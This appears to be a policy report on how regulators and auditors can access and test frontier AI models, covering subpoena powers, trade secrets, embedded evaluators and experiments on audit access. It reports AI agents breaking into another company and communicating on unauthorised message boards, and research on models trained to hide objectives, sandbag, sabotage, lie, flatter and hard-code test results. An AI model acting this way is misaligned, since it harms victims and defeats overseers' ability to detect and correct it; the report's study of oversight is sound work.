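In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency was looking into possible consumer protection violations and reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI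 safety probe*.

Testimony can reveal facts that are not in any file, such as who knew about an incident and why they waited to report it. The FTC can also ask about a model that a company has never sold, provided the answers bear on a possible violation, so it does not face the EU's dispute over research. If a company refuses a subpoena, the FTC cannot fine it for that alone and has to ask a federal court to order compliance. The agency also has no specific power to test a model. Its inquiry has to concern something like a false promise of safety, whereas the AI Office can check whether a provider did its risk assessment properly.

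Other American agencies have had weaker legal powers. NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a federal report, quoted researcher Alex Engler's finding that many agencies could neither subpoena code, models and documentation nor audit a system.

State laws on frontier models mainly require companies to publish and report information. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, but the law gives officials no right to test a model. New York's RAISE Act also relies on disclosure. A state that sues can demand internal documents through the court, but usually only after the harm has happened.

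The US federal government has relied on agreements with companies to test models. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major new models before and after release. Such agreements let testers start without a legal dispute, and companies may share more when they do not expect a fine. But a company can end the agreement or leave out a model without penalty.

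### Britain and China

The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models by agreement. Anthropic did not let it test Mythos 5.1 before release (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026), and the institute had no legal power to insist. A few days later Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to hosting outside evaluators.

In Britain, compulsory powers belong to regulators of particular fields. The Financial Conduct Authority can order a bank to pay for an expert review of its AI assistant, but it normally has no such power over the AI company that supplies the model. The Information Commissioner can inspect how an organisation processes personal data. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require the online services it supervises to demonstrate their algorithms in a live test, which is a more specific testing power than any the FTC has. None of these British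 regulators has a general mandate to check frontier models for catastrophic risks.

In China, a public chatbot has to pass a security assessment before release, and an official technical standard from 2024 describes how companies should prepare. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers to a random sample of 1,000 have to be acceptable. Many of the questions concern political content, so a good score is weak evidence of whether a model could attack a computer network. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials have also asked models their own questions during reviews.

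After an AI service launches, Chinese authorities can require its provider to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works. They can also require the provider to give technical help with an inspection. They can make these demands without first suspecting the provider of a violation. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, the authorities can suspend the service.

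| Authority | What it can demand | Can it test the model? | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Documentation and other information it needs to check compliance | Yes, itself or through experts | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU national authorities | Documentation and data on high-risk systems, and source code under two conditions | Yes | Fines under national procedures |
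| US FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony | No specific power | A court can order compliance |
| California, under SB 53 | Incident reports and summaries of internal risk assessments | No | Court penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing | Only by agreement | No penalty |
| Chinese authorities | Explanations of data, labelling and algorithms | Yes, including before launch | Warnings, orders or suspension |

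### Access without expertise

Martino Lena thinks access is necessary but doubts that it achieves much while AI companies define the terms. One of her examples is how OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for dangerous abilities. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous requests, so when it refuses a test task, the evaluators cannot tell whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done what it refused to do.

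Suppose a model is given 100 dangerous tasks, completes 30, fails 20 and refuses 50. OpenAI's method counts refusals as successes, so the model would score 80%. A company that counted refusals as failures would report 30% for the same behaviour. An official who received both reports under Article 91 might conclude that the second model was much safer, even though both companies had answered truthfully.

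OpenAI disclosed its choice, which is the more cautious one. Martino Lena objects that the company presented it as a technical detail and that the law did not require the company to identify it as a judgement. She wants the AI Office to keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so that it can compare them across companies without having to prescribe an answer.

Under Article 92, the AI Office could solve the scoring problem more directly by giving both models the same tasks and counting refusals in the same way. It would still have to choose how to count them, but it would make that choice once and in the open. For this it needs evaluators more than extra legal powers. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and two other organisations ask the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also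 want it to develop the capacity to verify what companies claim about their computing power and test results.

Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that powers influence companies long before regulators use them. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports that the EU insists the AI Act is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of large fines or bans. The number of training-data summaries rose sharply before the AI Office had sent any formal requests, which supports this argument.

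The summaries also show the limits of that influence. A company that doesn't publish one is easy to catch because anyone can see that it's missing. But many of the published summaries were vague, and the two companies' voluntary documents about the break-ins did not satisfy the AI Office either. A fine for misleading answers deters a company only if it thinks someone at the Office could recognise one. Checking a claim about what a model can do may require a specialist with access to the model and several weeks to test it.

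## Outside auditors, trade secrets and secure access

AI companies give four main reasons for refusing to let outsiders examine a model closely: trade secrets, user privacy, theft of the weights, and the danger that someone will copy the model through its outputs. All four are real concerns, but how much each should count depends on who wants access and what they would take away.

### The four objections

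Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, explains that EU law treats information as a trade secret if it is secret, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The protection has no time limit. An AI company's mix of training data could qualify, and so could its record of failed experiments, which might save a competitor months of work. Even a bank's 30% limit on loan repayments might qualify, so, as Söderlund notes, secrecy can turn the simplest algorithm into a black box for outsiders.

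Organisations also worry that people will game a system once they know how it works. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* gives the example of a university's cheating detector, which a student could evade if she knew what it looked for. This is a good argument against publishing the details, but it hardly applies to showing them to a regulator.

Privacy matters most for logs and training data. A bank's customers, for example, did not agree to let a researcher read their chats.

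A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A thief could run the model without the company's filters or logs, and the company could never get it back. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes weights as a valuable target for attackers, including states, and calls for developers to guard against insiders as well as outsiders.

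*Distillation* means copying a model by collecting its answers and training a cheaper model to imitate them. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that ordinary customers can already try this. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing it with more than 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An auditor who asks 10,000 questions about overdraft fees collects less than a thousandth as many answers.

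| Objection | Regulator | Auditor under contract | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Weak, because officials have a legal duty of secrecy | Moderate, because the auditor may work for a rival next year | Strong for internal files, because researchers want to publish |
| Users' privacy | Moderate, because an authority seldom needs names | Moderate, for the same reason | Strong for raw conversations |
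| Theft of weights | Weak on the company's own machines, strong if the authority wants a copy | Weak on the company's own machines, strong for a copy | Strong, unless the weights are already public |
| Copying through outputs | Weak | Weak, because the company can count and limit queries | Weak, because any paying customer can try it |

The third row matters most for designing inspections. An authority that stored the weights of every leading model would become one of the world's most attractive targets for theft. If its inspectors work on the company's machines instead, the authority holds no copy that could be stolen.

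### What the law does about secrets

As Söderlund explains, the EU Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place any rule that requires companies to disclose information to authorities in the public interest, even if the information is a trade secret. A company therefore cannot refuse a regulator's request under the AI Act just by marking a file as confidential.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep what they learn confidential. The article expressly protects source code. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need, must secure it against intruders, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The GDPR similarly requires the staff of data protection authorities to keep professional secrets, even after they leave the job.

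Article 78 does not help an auditor whom a company hires on its own initiative, because she is not applying the Act. She signs a nondisclosure agreement instead, and the company's lawyers usually write the first draft.

A person who wants an explanation of a decision has no duty of secrecy, so the law needed another way to protect trade secrets. The Court of Justice provided one in its 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The company invoked its trade secrets, and Austrian law normally denied people access to their data where this would endanger such secrets. The court rejected such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the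 person's and decides how much she may see.

The two-input credit formula shows why someone has to do this weighing. An applicant with no missed payments might learn that the bank would have accepted repayments of up to about 31.7% of her income. Another, with one missed payment, might learn that his limit was about 16.7%. Each explanation is modest and useful, but because the formula is linear, the two applicants can combine them to work out the limit for every other applicant. Two such answers about a large neural network would reveal almost nothing about how it treats other applicants. An authority that has seen the model can tell these cases apart. The applicant cannot, and the bank has an interest in exaggerating how much an explanation would reveal.

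### Source code in trade agreements

Trade agreements protect source code by limiting what governments may demand from foreign companies. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since 2020, bars each country from requiring access to source code, or to algorithms expressed in it, as a condition for importing, selling or using another member's software. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, has a narrower ban that covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. The EU's trade agreement with Britain also contains a ban.

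These clauses have exceptions for authorities. Under the North American agreement, a regulator or court can demand code for a specific investigation, inspection or enforcement action if it protects the code from unauthorised disclosure. The agreement between the EU and Britain makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities and regulators that protect people's safety online, among others.

The North American agreement's wording would probably allow a supervisor to ask for the code of one suspicious credit model. A law that made every foreign developer file its code before selling anything would be harder to defend, because the demand would not be tied to a specific investigation. It is unclear whether the clauses protect model weights. The North American agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps for solving a problem, which fits a program much better than a file of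 numbers. In October 2023 the United States stopped supporting such a clause in talks at the World Trade Organization, to leave Congress room to regulate technology companies.

### Rooms, interfaces and intermediaries

An AI company can have outside auditors read confidential material on site, using company computers cut off from the internet, and check their notes when they leave. This prevents auditors from copying weights or documents, but not from remembering ideas. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. The auditors have to trust that the company's computers hold the real files.

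A secure remote interface lets an auditor examine a model while it stays on the company's servers. She might upload a program that feeds 10,000 fictitious loan applications to the bank's neural network and records certain activations for each. She receives the averages but never the weights. The company can log every query, limit the number of queries and block results that contain personal data. These controls address the risk of theft and most of the privacy problem. But the company can also watch her work. If it sees that she is testing how the model treats older applicants, it can prepare a response or a patch before she finishes.

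Brundage and colleagues also propose that an AI system could summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read directly. That would protect the material well, but the auditors would have to trust the summary.

A third arrangement relies on people. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale proposed "qualified transparency", in which a trusted intermediary sees everything, keeps it secret, and acts on it for the public. This prevents rivals from learning a company's methods without leaving the company to judge itself. Söderlund argues that the intermediary must be expert, impartial and able to enforce its conclusions. In her view, the AI Act largely sets up such a system, with public authorities as the intermediaries. She has doubts about how well it will work, because providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, so the authorities will see only some of them, and because national authorities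 have a very wide range of systems to oversee.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face combined several of these arrangements. OpenAI gave access to three researchers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

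The researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions on 29 July:

1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only under test?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the test contribute to their behaviour?

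OpenAI asked for the seventh question, which is fair but also the most likely to shift some of the blame from the models to the test. All other questions were out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread, and whether its planned remedies were any good. OpenAI also chose the dates covered, 26 June to 13 July. It had publicly described agents using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and attacking OpenAI's infrastructure after 13 July, but the researchers could not investigate either.

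According to The Decoder, METR had earlier said that a full investigation would need to include tracing the behaviour to particular training runs and checking whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause, which could take weeks or months. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. After they pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all.

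The return visits gave the researchers far more material. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, covering the vast majority of the agents that had used the main message board. If the work had stopped after two days as planned, their report would have relied on only the 285 transcripts picked by the company under investigation.

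The investigators could not query the main model involved, an internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it meant the investigators could only read what the agents had done. They could not change the task slightly to see whether the agents would do it again. They also could not search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each dataset. OpenAI provided several.

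METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. Without them, three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The researchers gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that Sol had lied to them but could not rule it out, and they noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about.

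OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The researchers' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. In return, METR could state at the top of its report whether anything important had been left out without a note in the text saying so. It stated that nothing had been. Without such a statement, readers could not have known whether the cuts were harmless or had removed the main finding.

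METR stands by its conclusions and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It also admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected its judgement calls during editing and redaction. This admission is a strong argument for giving investigators a legal right of access. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, doesn't need an airline's invitation. It decides the scope of its own inquiries, can subpoena records, and writes its reports without the airline's approval, although the airline and the manufacturer supply technical help.

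No law required OpenAI to let METR investigate the break-in. Goyal and colleagues call METR's investigation the only external one and treat its terms as evidence that auditors' authority is unresolved. They suggest that an auditor who can't get access to a model's internals might bargain for more data or computing power instead, an idea they tested in experiments.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors can report that "we found no serious problems" whether they relied on company documents or had months of unrestricted access. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors attach one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to such statements, so that readers know how much checking supports them.

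| Level | Access and reliance on the company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Some non-public access, usually to a particular system; the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, and their proposed baseline for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information about the company as a whole, and less reliance on its statements | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
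| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems and processes, with few assumptions left unchecked | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of safety decisions, and interviews with staff. The top level is so demanding because ruling out deception requires the auditor to check that the company has withheld nothing, such as a training run missing from the files it handed over.

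The Hugging Face investigation looked at one incident and was not an audit of this kind, but it can be roughly placed on the same scale. The investigators saw raw reasoning that companies rarely show anyone. However, they relied on datasets that OpenAI had assembled and on its word that the transcripts were unredacted. Measured by that reliance, the investigation was close to the bottom of the scale.

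Brundage and colleagues argue that audit findings should also expire as soon as an assumption behind them stops being true. If the bank's auditor approved the assistant on the assumption that it could not block cards, her approval would lapse the day the bank let it block them. Periodic deep reviews would cover slow-changing matters such as safety culture, while automatic monitoring would track settings that can change overnight.

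They would let companies publish a redacted report while the full version goes to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. This would have improved the Hugging Face arrangement with little disadvantage to OpenAI. The AI Office could have received all of the 100-odd passages under the secrecy rules of Article 78, and OpenAI's competitors would still have seen only 30.

### Evaluators who stay

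Things often go wrong in an AI company between auditors' visits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The risk also depends on the company's own controls, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, which an outsider who tests only the model cannot see. Apollo evaluates AI models and wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still convincing, because the agents broke out during a test inside OpenAI, before any outside evaluator would normally have been involved.

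In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun work on these terms and would publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

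OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds the agreements fall short of that promise. No law backs either company's offer, so the companies decide what "employee-like" means.

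The main danger of embedding is capture, in which inspectors come to share the outlook of the people they inspect. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that financial auditors with comparable ties would have to step aside, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Anthropic does require its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Friendships and hopes of a future job are harder to exclude because they are harder to define in a rule.

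Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom authorities station inside large banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot send its supervisors home, and that is the most important difference. But even supervisors with a legal right of entry can become too deferential. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, why its supervisors had missed so much. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and avoided conflict with them, partly because they needed the banks' cooperation to get information.

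Some of the remedies are organisational. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, in either direction. They also propose a public-interest body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would organise evaluations around specific safety claims that evaluators try to verify or refute, with public reports of the results. Evaluators have less room to interpret the evidence in a company's favour when they test a claim such as "our monitors cover every internal agent" than when they ask generally whether the company is careful.

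Outside auditors can provide another check. Goyal and colleagues contrast a few embedded evaluators, who see a great deal, with a larger number of outside auditors, who see less but are more independent. An authority can use both. If the embedded team reports that a model rarely deceives users but a university group finds frequent deception in the public version, the authority knows to investigate the discrepancy.

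In a discussion paper published in October 2026, Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) of EU experts. The experts would join companies' work during development and testing, assess the risks, and intervene if necessary, even to slow or stop work on a dangerous model. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, said in Brussels on 1 December that companies' voluntary commitments were not enough and that governments had to take over the matter (Bede, 2026, *Tanács Zoltán*).

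The proposal addresses Gyges's point about authority, because a company could not dismiss a team that had a legal right to be there. It would not remove the other causes of capture. Martino Lena points out that additional experts still judge companies by standards the companies set, and a team that spends every day in one laboratory would be especially likely to adopt those standards. Staffing would also be difficult, because placing teams of six, the size of METR's at Anthropic, in ten companies would require 60 people, and the AI Office's evaluation unit started enforcement with 36. Another obstacle is that most leading laboratories are in the United States, where EU officials have no power to enter a building without the company's consent or an agreement with Washington.

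The power to stop a model is the most valuable part of the plan, but also the part that most threatens the inspectors' independence. Inspectors who have let a model's development continue at each stage would find it awkward to declare the model unsafe at the end, since people would ask why they had not acted sooner. The EU could reduce this problem by having the team inside the company report what it finds while officials in Brussels decide whether to intervene. It could also move inspectors to a different company every year or two, although they would need months to learn how each new laboratory works.

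## What each level of access lets an inspector find

In the early years of chatbots, outside auditors of private models mostly sent in questions and read the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued that nobody could audit a system properly that way. An inspector with only this black-box access can try a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so she has to guess which ones matter. If a bank's assistant quotes a wrong fee only to customers who mix two languages, she will miss the fault unless she thinks to mix them. When she gets a safe reply, she can't tell whether the model or a filter made it safe. A company that knows her test questions can also correct the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying fault.

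With white-box access, an inspector can calculate which changes to an input most increase the chance of a bad answer. Researchers built some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on an open-weight model, then trying them on the closed models. The inspector can also fine-tune the model to see whether this brings back dangerous knowledge the developer tried to suppress.

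Access to a model's internals can even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an inspector suspects that an assistant panders to its users' politics. She can only collect examples by asking it questions, but if she has access to its activations, she can check whether they carry any information about a user's politics. If they don't, the model has no basis for pandering. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that the methods for such checks were imperfect. They also wanted outside-the-box access, which includes access to training data, because searches of widely used training datasets had found hateful and child-abuse material that others had overlooked.

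Google took the opposite view in 2021, telling the EU that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. This argument has some merit for source code, but it does not work against access to weights or data.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) called black-box access the necessary minimum. Such access shows how the system behaves in practice, works for any kind of model and carries less risk for the company. The two positions are compatible, since black-box tests can prove that a fault exists but can rarely prove that there are none. An authority negotiating with a company also needs to know how much it would gain from a further level of access, which Cen later helped to measure.

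### Access, queries and computing power

Goyal and colleagues ran three simulated audits to see when one of these resources can replace another. A small neural network called a *probe* stood in for the auditor. The researchers trained it on cases with known answers, then scored it on new cases.

The researchers varied how far the probe could see into the model, how many queries it got, and how many adjustable weights it had, which was their measure of computing power. At the lowest level of access, the probe saw only the model's answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the *hidden layers*, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination 64 times with different random choices and drew lines through combinations that performed equally well, like contour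 lines on a map. Where a line connects a combination of much access and few queries with one of little access and many queries, an auditor can trade access for queries.

| Audit question | Models | Queries | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the average decisions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | More queries and a larger probe |
| Did the developer return the model's answer to this query or to a different one? | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | More access |
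| Is this reply a lie? | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts | Access to one hidden layer |

### Measuring a gap between groups

The fairness gap in the experiment is the difference between two groups' average decisions:

Δ = | E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0] |

Here f(x) is the model's decision on application x (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), A is the applicant's group, and E is the average over that group. If the bank's credit model approves 52% of applicants under 40 and 45% of older ones, the gap is 0.07.

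For probes with at least 10,000 weights, more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information an auditor needs. This reasoning doesn't depend on the model's size, so the result should apply to a real credit model better than most findings from small classifiers do.

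Ordinary statistics gives the number of queries a supervisor would need. Suppose she draws n applicants at random from each group and submits their details to the model. If p₁ and p₀ are the two approval rates, the margin of error at 95% confidence is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

When both rates are near one half, each p(1 − p) is about 0.25 and the margin becomes 1.96 × √(0.5/n). For a margin of 0.05, n has to be 0.5 × (1.96/0.05)², or about 770 queries per group and 1,540 in all. A measured gap of 0.07 would then mean a true gap of roughly 0.02 to 0.12, so the supervisor could rule out zero. With 50 queries per group, the most that Goyal and colleagues used, simple counting has a margin of about 0.20, and a gap of 0.07 could easily be chance. Their probes needed fewer queries because they had been trained on 1,155 other classifiers with known gaps, a collection that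 a supervisor looking at one bank does not have.

Halving the margin takes four times as many queries. Fewer are needed when approval rates are far from one half. At a rate of about 10%, about 280 queries per group would be enough. The supervisor needs a separate sample for each additional group it wants to compare.

The gap may have a cause other than age. If older applicants have more debt, for example, a model that ignores age would still approve fewer of them. An inspector could test whether age itself changes decisions by submitting fictitious applications that differ only in age, which also requires only the model's outputs.

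The supervisor should choose her measure of fairness before she asks for anything, as the dispute over COMPAS shows. American courts used this tool to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely to be rated high-risk. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another measure, *calibration*, because a given score implied the same risk for each group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that two audits can reach opposite conclusions from the same data. White-box access would not have settled the dispute. Both measures also depend on what people did afterwards, so for a credit model the supervisor would need repayment records, and querying the model cannot replace them.

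### Catching swapped answers

Now suppose the bank knows it is being tested. When the model refuses an older applicant, the bank sends the supervisor the model's answer for a similar applicant it approved. Goyal and colleagues simulated this trick and made it hard to detect by picking a substitute close to the real query, with the opposite decision and about the same confidence.

They scored the probes by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect probe scores 1.

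Probes given only the model's decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or number of queries. The word "approved" contains no information about the application that produced it. On average, access to the model's raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer another 0.05. The first layer is nearest the input, so it probably keeps details of the application that later layers discard. Queries beyond about 100 per model added little.

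These gains add up to only about 0.69, although that average includes probes that queried each model only once, which did hardly better than chance. The classifiers were also tiny, with five inputs and fewer than 900 weights, so the value of each layer could be quite different in a credit model with 200 inputs and 100,000 weights.

A careless cheat is much easier to catch. In a side experiment, the researchers substituted the nearest application with the opposite decision, without matching its confidence to the original's. Most of the substitutes were borderline cases with scores near zero, and they could be detected almost perfectly from the raw score alone. A supervisor who asks for scores along with decisions therefore makes cheating harder, with little extra work for the bank. If she has the weights, she can run the application again herself and compare the answers, provided the weights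 are from the model the bank really uses.

### Detecting lies

The third audit used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset in which models judge simple statements such as "Bishkek is a name of a city." A system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

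| What the probe saw | AUROC with 100 transcripts | AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus five more layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

With access to one hidden layer, an auditor scored slightly higher using 100 transcripts (0.92) than without it using 3,000 (0.90). The 0.90 score relies on word probabilities, which require grey-box access. An auditor with strict black-box access would score 0.86.

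Computing power hardly mattered. A probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035, and a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the simple credit score, did about as well as the neural probes. Running the transcripts through all four models took 2.4 hours of graphics-chip time. Frontier models would need more, but for this kind of audit an authority's main difficulty is getting the hidden layer from the company.

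The scores behind these averages differ widely between models. With 3,000 transcripts and only the reply text, smaller probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma. A legal minimum for access set using Gemma's results would be too low for Mistral.

The probes' scores fell sharply on other kinds of lies. In one set, models denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question after the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, they picked a wrong multiple-choice answer under similar pressure. In a third, they misdescribed their own character. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the score was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance.

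More access sometimes made this worse. On the multiple-choice lies, probes for Llama scored 0.57 with word probabilities and 0.49 with all the hidden layers. More training transcripts also lowered the average score on new lies once the probe had access to a hidden layer. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise a model that has been told to lie. Llama's scores fit this explanation, because they held up best on lies about character, where the system prompt sometimes also told the model to lie.

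This is a serious limit for a regulator, because a bank is unlikely to instruct its assistant to deceive customers. If the assistant falsely tells a customer that it has cancelled her card, a detector trained on instructed lies about cities may well miss it. A company that offers a lie detector as evidence should have to show how well it detects the kind of lie in question.

### Searching for an unknown fault

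In all three experiments the auditor knows what to look for, but inspectors often don't. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, led by Samuel Marks, studied this problem with an *auditing game*. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how training rewards answers, and to conceal that objective. Four teams then searched for the objective without knowing what it was.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams inspecting a model found what they were looking for. Goyal and colleagues add that a team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API did not. This supports Casper and colleagues, but the evidence comes from only one model and four teams. Because the weights and training data were provided together, the result can't show which of them mattered. If it was mainly the data, an authority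 could get much of the benefit without access to the weights.

People can't replay such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. They planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of a Llama model and trained the models not to disclose them. The behaviours included flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was correct.

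With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all black-box:

- *Text completion* (58.0%) has the model continue plain text outside the chat format.
- *User sampling* (53.2%) has the model write the user's next message.
- *Prefilling* (51.6%) forces the model to begin its reply with chosen words.

Each tool worked this well only when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for it. Without those prompts, none of the tools did better than ordinary chat.

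White-box tools gave mixed results. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by almost four percentage points. In a typical case, one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, the agent found the opposition once in 16 runs by chatting, eight times with a *sparse autoencoder* (a tool that breaks activations down into features people can name), and 15 times with text completion.

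The agent often failed to follow up on good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Another white-box tool, which adjusts activations to make a model more honest, led models to report faults they didn't have. The agent wasted time investigating these, and its success rate with that tool fell to 22.3%.

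AuditBench doesn't refute the case for white-box access, because a better investigator than Haiku 4.5, a small model, might make more of the same evidence. The results do show that access is of little use to an inspector who can't interpret what she gets. They also show that "black-box" covers very different kinds of access. The three best tools use only inputs and outputs, but an ordinary chat window offers none of them. A regulator who asks only for "API access" may get an interface that blocks the most productive tests.

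An inspector who can only talk to a model can still find a good deal. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours.

### When the model hides the fault

Concealment makes a large difference to what an inspector can find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's pre-release audit on models they had trained to sabotage the company openly. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared two harmless models.

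In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the UK AI Security Institute and its partners gave auditors a harder task. The auditors had to decide which of five models were *sandbagging*, or hiding what they could do. They classified one model correctly and flagged every model that was not sandbagging. When allowed to train the models further, they classified two correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

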